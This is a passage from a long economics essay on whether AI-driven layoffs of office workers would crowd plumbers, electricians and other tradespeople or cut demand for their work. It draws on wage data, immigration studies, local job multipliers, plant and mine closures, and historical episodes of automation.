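| Pay below which the lowest-paid tenth of electricians fall | $38,470 | $42,640 | +10.8% |
| Electricians on payrolls | 712,580 | 757,220 | +6.3% |

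After inflation, the typical electrician's pay fell by about 3 percent, which doesn't look like a sign of a severe shortage. Plumbers did no better in the first of those two years, when their median pay rose only 2.3 percent, to $62,970, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*. For construction and extraction workers as a whole, the median rose 2.0 percent in the year to May 2025, also slightly less than inflation, according to the staffing firm Amtec's *The State of U.S. Construction Wages (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026). Pay did rise fast for power-line installers, whom utilities need to expand the grid, partly for data centers.

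The number of electricians grew by about 3 percent a year, more than three times the rate the government projects for the coming decade. That growth and the fall in median real pay are what crowding would produce, but an influx of new apprentices would also lower the median without reducing the pay of anyone already in the trade. Beginners' pay is a better test, because an influx of displaced workers should have hurt pay at the bottom most. Pay at the bottom rose about 5 percent after inflation, which fits a shortage of recruits better than a surplus.

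Each of these yearly figures pools three years of survey answers, which blurs recent changes, and leaves out overtime and self-employed tradespeople. The figures end in May 2025, so they can't show whether office workers started switching to the trades in 2026. Trade-school enrollment would change sooner, but a rise would not by itself show crowding, since many students are school leavers who would have replaced retiring tradespeople anyway.

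### What newcomers did to pay in Norway

Immigration gives a better idea of how far pay falls when many people enter the building trades at once. After ten countries, including Poland and Lithuania, joined the European Union in 2004, their citizens could work in Norway more easily. Labor immigration rose from a couple of thousand people in 2004 to about 25,000 in 2012, and most went into construction. But plumbing and electrical work required Norwegian qualifications, and employers usually didn't accept foreign ones. Joinery, painting, flooring and roofing had no such requirement, and immigrants came to make up nearly half the workforce in several trades without one.

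Finseraas, Røed and Schøne (2018), in *Labour Immigration and Union Strength*, compared Norwegian men trained for open trades with men trained for protected ones. Among those who stayed in the same job, hourly pay in the open trades grew about 2 percent less after 2004. The gap was under 1 percent in 2004–2008 and 4.6 percent in 2009–2013, so it took years to build up even though many of the newcomers already knew the work. Men in the open trades were also employed for about a third of a year less between 2003 and 2013, out of roughly nine years.

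Those who stay in their jobs probably do best, so the 4.6 percent may understate the loss. Finseraas and colleagues also estimate the effect of the immigrant share directly, and find that each 10-point increase lowers pay by about 7.5 percent. They advise caution because this estimate assumes that licensing affected pay only by keeping immigrants out.

Two other studies estimate how much pay falls when the number of immigrants rises by 10 percent. *Immigration and Wages* (Bratsberg and Raaum, 2012) predicts a fall of 0.6 percent in Norwegian construction, and *The effect of immigrant labour on wages and price levels* (Wood, 2016), a thesis on Finland, puts the fall at 0.7 percent. Ten percent more immigrants is a much smaller change than 10 percent more workers. If immigrants are a tenth of a trade, it adds only 1 percent to the workforce.

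On that assumption, Bratsberg and Raaum's figure implies that 10 percent more workers would lower pay by about 6 percent. The direct estimate by Finseraas and colleagues implies nearly the same fall, because adding ten immigrants to a trade of 100 workers that already has ten would raise the immigrant share from 10 to 18 percent. For an American electrician on the median wage, 6 percent is $3,800 a year. The two-good model gave a fall of 14 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and about half that with an elasticity of 1, so the Norwegian evidence supports the smaller effect.

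The comparison with displaced office workers is imperfect. Unlike a former analyst, a Polish carpenter could do a Norwegian carpenter's job from the first week, so each American newcomer would at first affect skilled pay less. But immigrants tended to go where builders were busy, while displaced Americans might arrive during a slump, when the same number of newcomers would lower pay more. Norwegian wage agreements may also have kept pay from falling further.

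Lower pay for tradespeople can benefit customers. Wood finds that lower pay in Finnish construction led to lower house prices. Cheaper work could also persuade more households to go ahead with projects, which would make up part of what tradespeople lose.

Licensing helps newcomers to a trade as well as established workers. *Reducing the Immigrant Wage Gap Through Skill Regulation* uses Danish records from 2010 to 2019 to compare the pay of immigrants and natives. The gap is wider in carpentry and bricklaying, which don't require certification, than in plumbing and electrical work, which do. Certification also raises immigrants' pay more than twice as much in the trades that require it as in those that don't. A displaced American who finished an electrical apprenticeship would therefore probably be much better off than one who stayed a helper.

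### How fast crowding could spread

Because of these barriers, crowding would reach different parts of the trades at different times. The table assumes a large wave of layoffs in 2027. The dates for carpenters and painters are rough guesses, and the rules vary by state.

| Work | What a newcomer needs | When pay could start to suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers, laborers, simple handyman jobs | A willing employer or a few customers | Within months |
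| Carpentry, painting, flooring | Practice, and often no personal license | 2028 to 2030 |
| Electrical work and plumbing | An apprenticeship of four or five years, and usually a license | About 2032 |

Helpers are the most exposed to competition from displaced workers. They earn about as much as customer service staff, so displaced clerks could take these jobs without a big pay cut. American plumbers' helpers would also have no license to protect them, unlike the Norwegian plumbers in the study. Young people who want to enter a trade as helpers might find the jobs taken by 40-year-olds with office experience.

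Licensed trades are protected from new competition by the length of the training and also by the number of apprentices contractors can hire. Each apprentice needs a contractor with enough work to pay for 2,000 hours a year. If layoffs also reduced remodeling, contractors would hire fewer apprentices, and fewer new electricians would be licensed. A large increase in electricians therefore requires several years in which office workers lose their jobs while the trades stay busy, for example because of data centers. Electricians who did well in that boom could then face the extra competition just as construction slowed.

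In the meantime, crowding in helper jobs could help some licensed tradespeople. A master plumber who runs a small firm can pay helpers less and take on more jobs, keeping part of the savings if competitors don't cut prices as fast as wages fall. That advantage lasts until enough helpers finish their apprenticeships and open their own firms.

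## What happened to local workers when a major employer or industry shrank

When a town's biggest employer cuts jobs, local plumbers may lose customers and gain competitors. Some studies of places that lost factories, mines or large plants measured what happened to workers in other local industries. These studies come closest to a direct test of the pessimists' claim, because they capture a fall in those workers' pay or employment whether it came from lost customers or added competition. But most of the lost jobs were in factories and mines, not offices, and most of the other workers were in local services, of which the trades are only a part.

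### How many local jobs a well-paid job supports

Economists can also study the link when well-paid jobs arrive, by counting the other local jobs that follow. They call industries such as software tradable because they sell to customers everywhere. Employees in these industries spend part of their pay on local restaurants, dentists and builders. The local multiplier is the number of extra local service jobs for each new tradable job.

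The economist Enrico Moretti popularized the idea that new innovation jobs in a city create other jobs there. In a passage reprinted in Washington Monthly's *Attracting and Retaining the Skilled* (2013), he wrote that each innovation job creates five others, and he listed carpenters among the people who benefit. If the effect were equally strong in reverse, a city that lost 1,000 software engineers would lose 5,000 other jobs.

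The effect of tradable jobs on local service jobs is hard to measure because a city with good weather or a capable mayor might attract software firms and restaurants at the same time. Moretti predicted each city's growth in tradable jobs from its existing mix of industries and how fast each industry grew nationally. Suppose half of a city's tradable jobs are in car factories and half in software. If car jobs fall 10 percent nationally over a decade and software jobs grow 30 percent, the city's predicted growth is 10 percent. If restaurants grow faster in cities with higher predictions, the tradable jobs are the likely cause, since a city's weather and mayor don't determine national demand for software.

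This reasoning is weaker for a city big enough to affect the national figures. With some of Moretti's files, Van Dijk (2015), in *Local Multipliers In United States Cities*, exactly reproduced Moretti's estimate of 1.59 local jobs per tradable job. He then left each city out of the national growth rates used to predict its growth, and he counted services that cities sell elsewhere, such as New York's finance, as tradable. These and some smaller changes lowered the multiplier to 0.84. In his version, 10 percent growth in tradable jobs leads to 2.2 percent growth in local service jobs. Cities had about 3.8 local jobs for each tradable one, so each added tradable job leads to 0.22 × 3.8, or 0.84, local jobs.

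Van Dijk estimates that each additional skilled tradable job adds 1.46 local jobs, compared with Moretti's 2.52, but the margin of error on Van Dijk's figure includes zero. When the estimates are split by the skill level of the local jobs, skilled tradable jobs added some skilled local jobs but no unskilled ones. This suggests that an engineer's salary supports more work for dentists than for roofers, though the estimates are too rough to be sure.

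Several other researchers have tried since:

- Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, used more detailed industry data and counted all local jobs, including those at suppliers.
- Osman and Kemeny (2022), in *Local job multipliers revisited*, corrected several problems in earlier studies, such as samples that left out smaller places.
- The Bay Area Council Economic Institute (2022), which belongs to a business group, applied Moretti's framework to high-tech jobs.

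| Source | Extra local jobs per new job | Extra local jobs per new high-tech job |
|---|---|---|
| Moretti | 1.6 | nearly 5 (manufacturing only) |
| Van Dijk | 0.84 | no figure |
| Bartik and Sotherland | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.9 to 1.0, and close to 2 in tech clusters |
| Osman and Kemeny | 0.5 | under 1 |
| Bay Area Council Economic Institute | no figure | 4.4 |

Moretti's figure of five looks much too high. The only recent estimate near it comes from an organization with an interest in reporting a large number. The others suggest that when a city loses a tradable job, it loses between a third of a job and one job elsewhere in its economy, and that losing a tech job may eliminate about two others where tech firms cluster. Osman and Kemeny also find larger multipliers for better-paid industries and bigger cities, as one would expect if workers' spending matters.

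Bartik and Sotherland describe four ways a growing company affects the local economy. Its workers spend money locally, it buys more from local suppliers, and it can make neighboring firms more productive by attracting specialists and ideas. But its growth also raises rents and wages, which drives some other businesses away. Because rents and wages take years to adjust, Bartik and Sotherland expect multipliers to rise at first and then shrink. If job losses followed the same pattern in reverse, the worst years for a remodeler would come soon after the layoffs, before lower rents drew new employers to the city.

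In *The wider effects of high-technology employment*, Kemeny and Osman estimate that a 10 percent rise in a city's tech employment raises the pay of local service workers by only 0.1 to 0.7 percent after adjusting for living costs, or $50 to $350 a year for someone who earns $50,000. Migration may partly explain why the effect is small. *Local Multipliers, Unemployment and Migration* finds that people from other regions fill most of the extra local jobs and that existing residents gain no significant number.

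### What high earners pay other people to do

Mazzolari and Ragusa (2013), in *Spillovers from High-Skill Consumption to Low-Skill Labor Markets*, explain the link by the value of time. A lawyer who earns $100 an hour gains by paying someone $20 an hour to clean her house, but the cleaner has no reason to hire another cleaner. In American spending data for 2004, households headed by someone who had not finished high school spent 4.5 percent of their budget on services that people could do for themselves, such as cooking, cleaning, child care and repairs, compared with 11 percent for households headed by someone with a doctorate.

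If high earners create this work, it should grow fastest in cities where their pay is rising faster than other people's. Mazzolari and Ragusa compared 242 metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2005. The top tenth's share of a city's wages can also rise because low pay falls, which makes cleaners cheaper to hire, so they predicted top earners' pay from national raises in the occupations that each city's top earners had held in 1980. Where the top tenth's share of wages grew by 4 percentage points more than elsewhere over a decade, hours worked in these services grew about 8 percent more, or 16 percent more in a version with more controls. They estimate that high earners' spending may explain about a third of the 1990s growth in low-skill service jobs for people without a college education.

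The result covers little of the trades. The study's service category includes repair work along with restaurants, child care and personal care, but construction is a separate category. Construction also employs people at every pay level in fairly equal proportions, while the services in the study mostly employ the lowest-paid workers.

Their reasoning does suggest that trades could also lose work to do-it-yourself projects. A laid-off lawyer has less money and more time, so she may paint the living room herself, but she is much less likely to rewire it. This would hurt painters and handymen more than electricians, and painting and handyman jobs are also among the easiest for displaced workers to enter.

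### Five cases of local decline

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) studied competition from Chinese imports, which closed many American factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied industrial robots in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). In *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (2017), Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg studied German districts where one large plant laid off at least 500 people. *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust* (2004), by Black, McKinnish and Sanders, covers the coal industry in the 1970s and 1980s, and *The Local Economic Impact of Coal Mine Closures* (2026), by Nason, Scavette and Stephens, covers the 2010s.

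| Study | Shock | Comparison | Effect on other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | Chinese imports, 1990–2007 | 722 American local labor markets with more or less exposure | Weekly pay outside manufacturing 0.76% lower for each extra $1,000 of imports per worker |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Industrial robots, from 1990 | American local labor markets with more or less exposure | For all workers together, pay 0.42% lower for each extra robot per 1,000 workers |
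| Gathmann and colleagues | Layoffs at large German plants, 1981–2004 | Districts with a similar mix of industries | 0.4 local-service jobs lost per job cut, no lasting fall in pay |
| Black and colleagues | Collapse of coal mining, 1983–1989 | 32 coal counties and 139 counties without coal | 0.35 local jobs lost per mining job |
| Nason and colleagues | Coal mine closures, 2011–2016 | 81 counties that lost mines and 39 coal counties that did not | 1 other job lost per coal job |

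The robot study is the only one of the five about automation, but its averages include the factory workers whom robots replaced, so it is a weak guide to how everyone else fared. The share of people with jobs also fell by 0.2 percentage points for each extra robot per 1,000 workers. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary of an earlier version, reports Acemoglu and Restrepo's warning that the net effect on the labor market is hard to measure.

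### Lost customers or new competitors

Chinese imports had a modest effect on workers outside manufacturing in a typical area. Imports from China grew by about $3,000 per American worker between 1990 and 2007. By the estimate in the table, that growth left their pay about 2.3 percent lower than it would have been in an area with no exposure, or about $1,100 a year for someone who earns $50,000.

Changes in employment can help show whether pay fell because local firms lost customers or because more workers competed for the same jobs. If a town's service firms lose customers, they cut both pay and jobs. If laid-off factory workers apply to those firms, pay falls but the number of service jobs rises, because firms hire more people when labor is cheaper. Autor and colleagues found that pay outside manufacturing fell while the number of jobs there hardly changed. They interpret this as a mixture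 of the two, which fits the data if the opposite effects on jobs roughly canceled out.

People with a high school education or less, however, a group that probably includes many tradespeople, lost almost as many jobs outside manufacturing as inside it. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, the share of this group with a manufacturing job fell by 0.58 percentage points, and the share with a job elsewhere fell by 0.53 points. Autor and colleagues suggest that demand fell for local services such as construction, transport and shops. The fall in demand probably mattered more for this group than crowding did.

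Later research also makes simple crowding look less likely. Equitable Growth (2025) reports that, over a longer period, most of the original factory workers in areas hit by Chinese imports did not move into other industries. The people who filled new jobs outside manufacturing were mostly younger, and many were immigrants. This is consistent with the evidence that displaced people look first for work that uses their old skills. But young people who would once have taken factory jobs might have become roofers instead, which would crowd roofing even if no laid-off machinists moved into it.

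### Fewer jobs but steady pay in Germany

The German layoffs reduced employment in local services but not pay. On average, a plant cut about 1,700 jobs, or 1.9 percent of all jobs in its district. Four years later, employment in local services was 1.4 percent lower than in similar districts. Local services provided 54 percent of all jobs, so this was a loss of about 0.76 percent of the district's jobs, or 0.4 jobs for each one the plant had cut. Gathmann and colleagues suggest that pay may have held steady because employers were unable to cut wages, or because people moved away or stopped looking for work instead of competing for the remaining jobs.

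Employment barely fell among workers under 50, because they found jobs in other districts. Workers over 50 rarely moved, and four years later they were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job than similar workers elsewhere. An older tradesperson with a house, a van and a list of local customers would be in a similar position.

The biggest losses were at other firms in the plant's industry, where employment fell 5 percent. Gathmann and colleagues think the plant and these firms had depended on each other for skilled workers and ideas. If software companies in Seattle depend on each other in the same way, layoffs at one could shrink the others, and remodelers would lose clients at all of them.

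Vom Berge and Schmillen (2023) did not find such losses in *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment*, which also studied German mass layoffs, using the exact distances between workplaces. They found that local spillovers softened the damage. Gathmann and colleagues, commenting on earlier work by the same pair, attribute the difference to the size of the layoffs, since their own sample contains only very large plants that dominate a local economy. If they are right, a town with one big insurer is at greater risk than a city where fifty midsize firms each lose a few people.

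### Coal towns

In coal counties, each new mining job during the 1970s boom brought 0.17 jobs in local businesses, while each mining job lost in the 1980s bust took away 0.35. Black and colleagues suggest the difference arose because more people left during the bust than had arrived during the boom, and people who leave no longer spend money locally. If the same is true of office jobs, multipliers measured in growing cities are too low for shrinking ones. The coal figures are averages across construction, shops and other services, so they could be too high or too low for builders.

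The damage from the 2010s closures was about three times as large per job. Nason and colleagues attribute this to miners' pay, which was 53 percent above the local average in 1986 and 102 percent above it in 2011. A county loses more spending when the lost job paid twice the local average. Many of the professionals who might lose jobs to AI also earn around twice what their neighbors do, so their job losses would also take more spending away from tradespeople.

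However, this evidence is weaker than it first appears, because most of the jobs lost in the 2010s were in mining and in industries that probably served the mines, such as trucking and support services. *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Demand Shocks for Coal Country* (Kraynak 2025) also finds that jobs and pay fell mainly in mining and adjacent industries. Most of these suppliers lost business because the mines stopped buying from them, not because miners stopped spending.

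Tradespeople can lose work in this way too. An electrician who maintains a mine's equipment loses the contract when the mine closes, and one who fits out offices loses work when a law firm gives up two floors of its office. Private businesses account for a third of American construction spending, and part of that comes from office owners and tenants. A commercial electrician could therefore lose work even if laid-off lawyers kept remodeling their kitchens.

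By 2016, counties that lost mines had 4 percent fewer jobs and 8 percent lower total wages than the comparison counties. By 2021, the gaps had grown to 6 and 10 percent. The unemployment gap narrowed over those five years, but only because people left the labor force.

### Washington, San Francisco and Seattle as test cases

The federal job cuts of 2025 around Washington and the technology layoffs in San Francisco and Seattle are closer to what AI might do than factory and mine closures are. The people who lost their jobs were mostly office workers, and many were well paid, so they were more likely than factory workers or miners to buy $50,000 kitchens.

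If a metropolitan area lost 10,000 tech jobs, it would also lose roughly 20,000 other local jobs by Bartik and Sotherland's multiplier for tech clusters, and fewer than 10,000 by Osman and Kemeny's. If a tenth of those other jobs were in the trades, which is a little more than the trades' share of all American jobs, about 2,000 tradespeople would be out of work by the first estimate and fewer than 1,000 by the second.

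A calculation from household budgets gives a much smaller number. If 10,000 households in the top fifth stopped spending on their homes entirely, contractors would lose about $109 million a year. Assuming again that a third of this pays workers on site, at $100,000 each including benefits and overhead, that is about 360 jobs. The multipliers may be higher because they also include lost work for businesses and on houses that nobody builds because people have moved away. If so, canceled remodels would be the smaller part of the trades' losses. Or the multipliers may be too high for the trades.

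When the government cuts a salary, no company makes a higher profit and no product gets cheaper, so Washington shows what happens when salaries are lost and little of the money comes back through the private economy. In Seattle and San Francisco, by contrast, rising share prices could replace some of the lost spending and might keep remodelers busy, but share prices would not have this effect in a city with few shareholders.

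Layoffs may not reduce spending on tradespeople right away. Many federal employees who accepted the 2025 offer to resign stayed on the payroll for months after they stopped working, and in the Chase bank records, spending on home improvement held up until unemployment benefits ended. A healthy year for contractors right after a round of layoffs would therefore be weak evidence that they had escaped the effects. House prices would probably take longer still to fall, but a fall could spread the loss to people who kept their jobs, as Mian and Sufi's comparison of American counties suggests.

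High mortgage rates have also held back remodeling, so a fair test would compare neighborhoods within one city, which all face the same rates. If building permits fell much more in neighborhoods with many software engineers than in similar neighborhoods with many doctors, the layoffs would be the likely cause.

### Why a town can mislead about a country

All of these studies compare places with each other, so they miss anything that changes every place equally. Suppose cheap imports raised real pay by 1 percent everywhere, and pay in towns with closed factories ended up 2 percent behind the rest. The comparison would show a loss of 2 percent, although people in those towns were only 1 percent worse off than before. If imports had instead lowered pay by 1 percent everywhere, the comparison would still show a loss of 2 percent, but the actual loss would be 3 percent. Autor and colleagues acknowledge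 that they cannot rule out such national effects.

Local results overstate the harm to a whole country because some of the gains go elsewhere. When an insurer closes an office, the town loses the salaries, but the savings go to shareholders and customers across the country. If they spend the money on new roofs, most of the roofers who benefit are in other towns. For Chinese imports, the overstatement may be small. *The China shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) reported that, nationally, other industries had not yet added the jobs that economists had expected to make up for the factory losses.

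Local studies also understate the harm, because much of the lost spending falls outside the town. When a laid-off claims adjuster cancels a bathroom remodel and puts off buying a car, a local tile setter and a distant car factory both lose a sale, but a study of the town counts only the tile setter's loss. Chodorow-Reich (2019) reviews research on government spending in American regions and finds that an extra dollar raised local output by about $1.80 on average. He concludes that about $1.70 is a rough lower bound on the national effect if the central bank does not react, because so much local spending leaks out to other regions.

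Towns also receive government payments funded mostly by taxpayers elsewhere. For each $1,000 of extra Chinese imports per worker, household earnings fell by about $549 a year per working-age adult, and government payments rose by about $58 per resident. A whole country has to fund its own payments, so local results are too optimistic as a guide to national effects, but only slightly, because the payments are small.

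Migration makes local studies underestimate crowding and overestimate the loss of customers. When a displaced analyst moves from Seattle to Denver, Seattle loses a competitor for helper jobs and a customer for its remodelers, and Denver gains both. *Shocking Germany* (Krebs 2018) models the German economy and finds that migration between counties shrinks the change in a county's employment rate by 70 percent on average, so a shock that would have lowered the rate by 10 points typically lowers it by 3. If AI displaced office workers in every city at once, moving would help few of them, and crowding could be worse than anything the German layoffs caused. Americans hit by Chinese imports hardly moved, so migration probably biases Autor and colleagues' results less.

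The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country and does not cut it when only a coal county or Seattle has a bad year. It would probably cut rates in a national slump, so local studies overstate the damage that similar layoffs would do nationwide, as long as the Fed is able and willing to act.

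## Who became richer and poorer after earlier waves of automation

Studies of single towns can't show who ends up ahead in a whole country, but earlier waves of automation lasted long enough for historians to follow the winners and losers for decades. In each case, they have far more evidence on the people whom machines replaced than on the builders and repairers who kept their jobs, about whom little is known.

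### Engels' pause

In the early decades of the 19th century, British output grew while wages hardly did. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who had described it in his 1845 book on the English working class. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) compares how much the average worker produced with what the average wage could buy.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
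|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

In Allen's account, the new technology required a lot of capital, both for factory machines and for the houses and streets that workers needed when they moved to the towns. Workers on average saved nothing, so the money had to come from profits and rents. Capitalists saved about 20 percent of their profits and landowners about 14 percent of their rents. Because capital was scarce, the return on it rose from about 10 percent a year in the late 18th century to over 20 percent by the middle of the 19th. Profits grew from 20 percent of national income to over 40 percent, while labor's share fell from about 60 percent to about 50 percent.

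The pause eventually ended because capitalists invested part of their high profits. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. Population growth had prolonged the pause, since each extra worker needed equipment and housing. In Allen's simulation without population growth, the pause disappears.

Much of the investment went into housing and public works, so the owners' gains paid bricklayers and carpenters. Optimists expect AI profits to reach the trades in the same way. But investment rose slowly, from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s.

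### Challenges to the pause

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, uses newer estimates of British output and finds a much smaller gap between output per worker and real wages. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by about 16 percent and real wages by about 12 percent. Wages fell further behind after 1820 but had made up most of the difference by 1850. On this reading, workers gained little mainly because the economy grew slowly.

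Crafts also disputes the fall in labor's share. Workers spent much of their pay on food, while British factories made cloth that was quickly getting cheaper, so a wage that bought little more bread could still buy a lot more cloth. Labor's share depends on wages relative to the prices of what the country produced, and on that basis it rose from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860. Profits did grow, but the gain came out of landowners' rents.

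Others think that wages themselves rose faster. Clark (2005) used the pay of building workers in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, and Clark's later estimates put the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 at 46.5 percent. Humphries and Weisdorf get 35 percent in *Unreal wages?*, which uses the pay of workers hired by the year because nobody knows how many days a year day laborers worked. Allen replies that Clark's price index is faulty, and that wages paused even when measured with that index, though less markedly.

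The claim that wages grew slowly before about 1830 holds up better against most of these challenges than the claim that owners took a larger share from workers. Averages also don't show who lost the most.

### Hand spinners and handloom weavers

Around 1770, about 700,000 people in Britain, nearly all of them women, spun yarn by hand. They made up about 8 percent of the population, according to economic historian Ben Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. By 1830, machines had raised output per spinner more than a hundredfold. In 1851, the new textile factories employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

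No unemployment statistics exist for the period, so Schneider used local reports. A government survey about poverty in 1834 received answers from 1,563 parishes. About 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 percent reported none. Schneider also traced places that the writer Arthur Young had visited around 1770. Spinning had been common in over 40 percent of them, but by the 1830s none reported any.

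Some displaced spinners took up weaving. Mechanized spinning had made weaving more valuable because weavers still had to turn the cheap yarn into cloth on handlooms at home. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the number of handloom weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. In the best years, they earned two or three times as much as a laborer.

Weavers' average weekly wage then fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Over the same years the number of weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000. Weaving was easy to learn and took little money to start, so newcomers kept arriving, and weavers who wanted to leave had few better jobs nearby.

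Crowding probably explains part of the fall in weavers' pay, and power looms the rest. Power looms wove only about 10 percent of British cotton cloth in 1820, which suggests that crowding mattered. But if new weavers affected pay as much as newcomers did in Norwegian construction, a 30 percent rise in their number would have lowered it by less than a fifth, and it fell by almost three-fifths. The timing of the fall is also uncertain. Allen's estimates, based on the price of cloth, put the end of the weavers' good years at about 1817 and most of the collapse in the 1820s, when power looms were spreading fast.

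### High pay as a reason to automate

Allen argues that the weavers' high pay helped destroy their trade. The first commercially successful power loom, from 1802, averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good handloom weaver managed about 65. The slower loom could compete because weavers were expensive to employ.

A standard piece of cloth sold for about 300 pence in the weavers' best years. It would have sold for about 245 pence if weavers had earned their old wage, 70 percent of a building laborer's. At that price, a power loom would have needed about 70 shuttle passes a minute to cover its costs, and looms reached that speed only around 1820. Inventors would have had to pay for nearly two more decades of improvements before earning anything. Low-paid weavers in the north of Ireland kept making linen by hand until wages rose in the 1850s, even though a slightly modified power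 loom could have done the work.

The same could happen to the trades. If AI makes office work cheap and tradespeople scarce, plumbers' pay goes up, and so does the potential profit from building a robot that can do part of their job. A clumsy machine that would lose money today might be profitable if plumbers earned twice as much. So the gains in the optimistic case may not last.

### What happened to British builders

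No machine replaced British builders in this period, so they are the closest match to today's tradespeople. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce Clark's figures for builders' average daily pay in pence, not adjusted for inflation.

| Decade | Craftsmen | Helpers | Craftsmen's pay as a multiple of helpers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780s | 23.4 | 15.3 | 1.53 |
| 1800s | 35.9 | 23.9 | 1.51 |
| 1820s | 42.1 | 27.0 | 1.56 |
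| 1850s | 45.6 | 30.1 | 1.52 |

Consumer prices rose about 10 percent between the early 1800s and the early to mid-1820s. Building craftsmen's pay rose 17 percent between those decades and their helpers' pay rose 13 percent, so builders were slightly better off after inflation. Acemoglu and Johnson see little evidence of growth in building wages, but Allen finds that building laborers' real earnings rose steadily in Lancashire, the center of the cotton industry. These laborers earned about as much as handloom weavers around 1770 and three to four times as much by the middle of the 19th century. Much of that gap comes from the collapse in weavers' earnings, and Lancashire was growing faster than most of the country.

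Building helpers' pay kept pace with craftsmen's. If displaced spinners and weavers had crowded into building, helpers' pay should have suffered first, because their work took the least training. However, most spinners were women, whom builders rarely hired, and many weavers stayed at their looms.

Day wages don't show how many days builders worked or what master builders earned from their businesses. These figures also don't cover plumbers separately.

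Workers who kept their jobs could also become poorer if their family members lost income. According to Allen, farm laborers' real earnings changed little, but many of their wives lost the income from spinning. These families ate potatoes and porridge instead of the white bread and beef that had made up a respectable diet.

### Telephone operators

American telephone companies replaced most local operators with dial equipment between 1920 and 1940, one city at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, use the uneven timing to measure the effects. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939. Changes in Lawrence that didn't happen in Lowell are probably due to the switch. The study compares 2,846 cities and towns, 261 of which had switched by 1940.

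When a city switched to mechanical telephone switching, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. These jobs made up about 2 percent of employment among young, white, American-born women, the group from which the companies hired. But few operators stayed long, so a larger share of women held the job at some point, and automation may have eliminated a first job for 10 to 15 percent of the age groups that relied on it most.

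Feigenbaum and Gross followed telephone operators from one census to the next. Ten years later, those in cities that had switched to dial service were less likely to have a job than similar women elsewhere, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that, a year later, 18 worked for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, often at lower pay.

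Young women who entered the job market afterwards were as likely to work as those who had entered before. More of them worked as secretaries and typists, or in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

Feigenbaum and Gross find no evidence that local pay settled at a much lower level after displaced workers began competing with existing waitresses and typists, though the wage data are limited. Displacement did more damage in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression, when employers had less reason to create new jobs. This is consistent with the fear that displaced office workers would crowd the trades most in a slump.

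The study doesn't cover plumbers or electricians. Few operators would have considered those trades, and probably few hired tradespeople for large projects. The shock was also much smaller than the one pessimists expect from AI.

### Computers and service jobs since 1980

Computers mostly replaced routine work, such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive factory tasks. *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs...* (David Autor and David Dorn, 2013) studies workers without a college education. Between 1980 and 2005, the share of their working hours spent in service jobs, such as cleaning, cooking, child care and security, rose by more than half. Their real hourly pay in those jobs rose by about 11 percent, more than in other low-skill work.

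More workers would normally push pay down, so demand for services must have grown faster than the number of service workers. In Autor and Dorn's explanation, which resembles the Baumol effect, computers made goods cheaper, and people who want variety spend part of what they save on services that computers can't provide. Service work grew most in areas that had employed many people in routine jobs, and those areas also attracted more highly skilled workers.

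This is the most encouraging case for people in manual work, but it doesn't include the trades, which Autor and Dorn count separately from service jobs. It also comes from a time when high earners were doing well enough to afford more cleaners and restaurant meals.

The wages of workers who specialized in routine work in fast-automating industries fell behind those of other workers. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) divides Americans into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and birthplace. It estimates how many of each group's tasks machines had taken over, based on the industries and routine jobs in which the group's members used to work. Differences in this measure account for between 50 and 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure over four decades.

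Acemoglu and Johnson write that real wages have fallen significantly for less educated American workers since 1980. That group includes carpenters without a college degree, even if no machine can do carpentry. Studies that group workers only by education and age can't show whether those carpenters' wages rose or fell.

### How automation makes owners richer

Automation affects more than wages. *Uneven Growth* (Benjamin Moll, Łukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, 2022) explains how people who own capital can gain from it without working.

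In many standard models, automation raises the return on capital only temporarily. People respond to the higher return by saving more, the extra capital brings the return back down, and workers eventually receive the gains. In Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's model, people will hold more capital only if the return stays higher, so owners keep part of the gain permanently and wages can stagnate.

A stripped-down version shows the mathematics. Everyone earns the same wage. A household's total wealth, meaning its assets plus the present value of its future wages, grows at a rate g each year. Each year a fraction p of households loses its assets, for example when an owner dies and the estate is broken up, and starts again with only its wages. In the long run

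capital's share of income = g/p

share of income going to the top fraction q = q^(1 − g/p)

Suppose p is 4 percent and g is 1 percent. If capital's share is 25 percent, the top 1 percent of households receive 0.01^0.75, or 3.2 percent, of income. If automation raises capital's share to 35 percent, fortunes have to grow by 1.4 percent a year to supply the extra capital, and owners will save that much only if they earn a higher return. The top 1 percent then receive 5.0 percent of income, and the share of the top 0.1 percent roughly doubles, from 0.6 to 1.1 percent. The real shares are much higher because wages differ too, but inequality can grow even if everyone earns the same wage.

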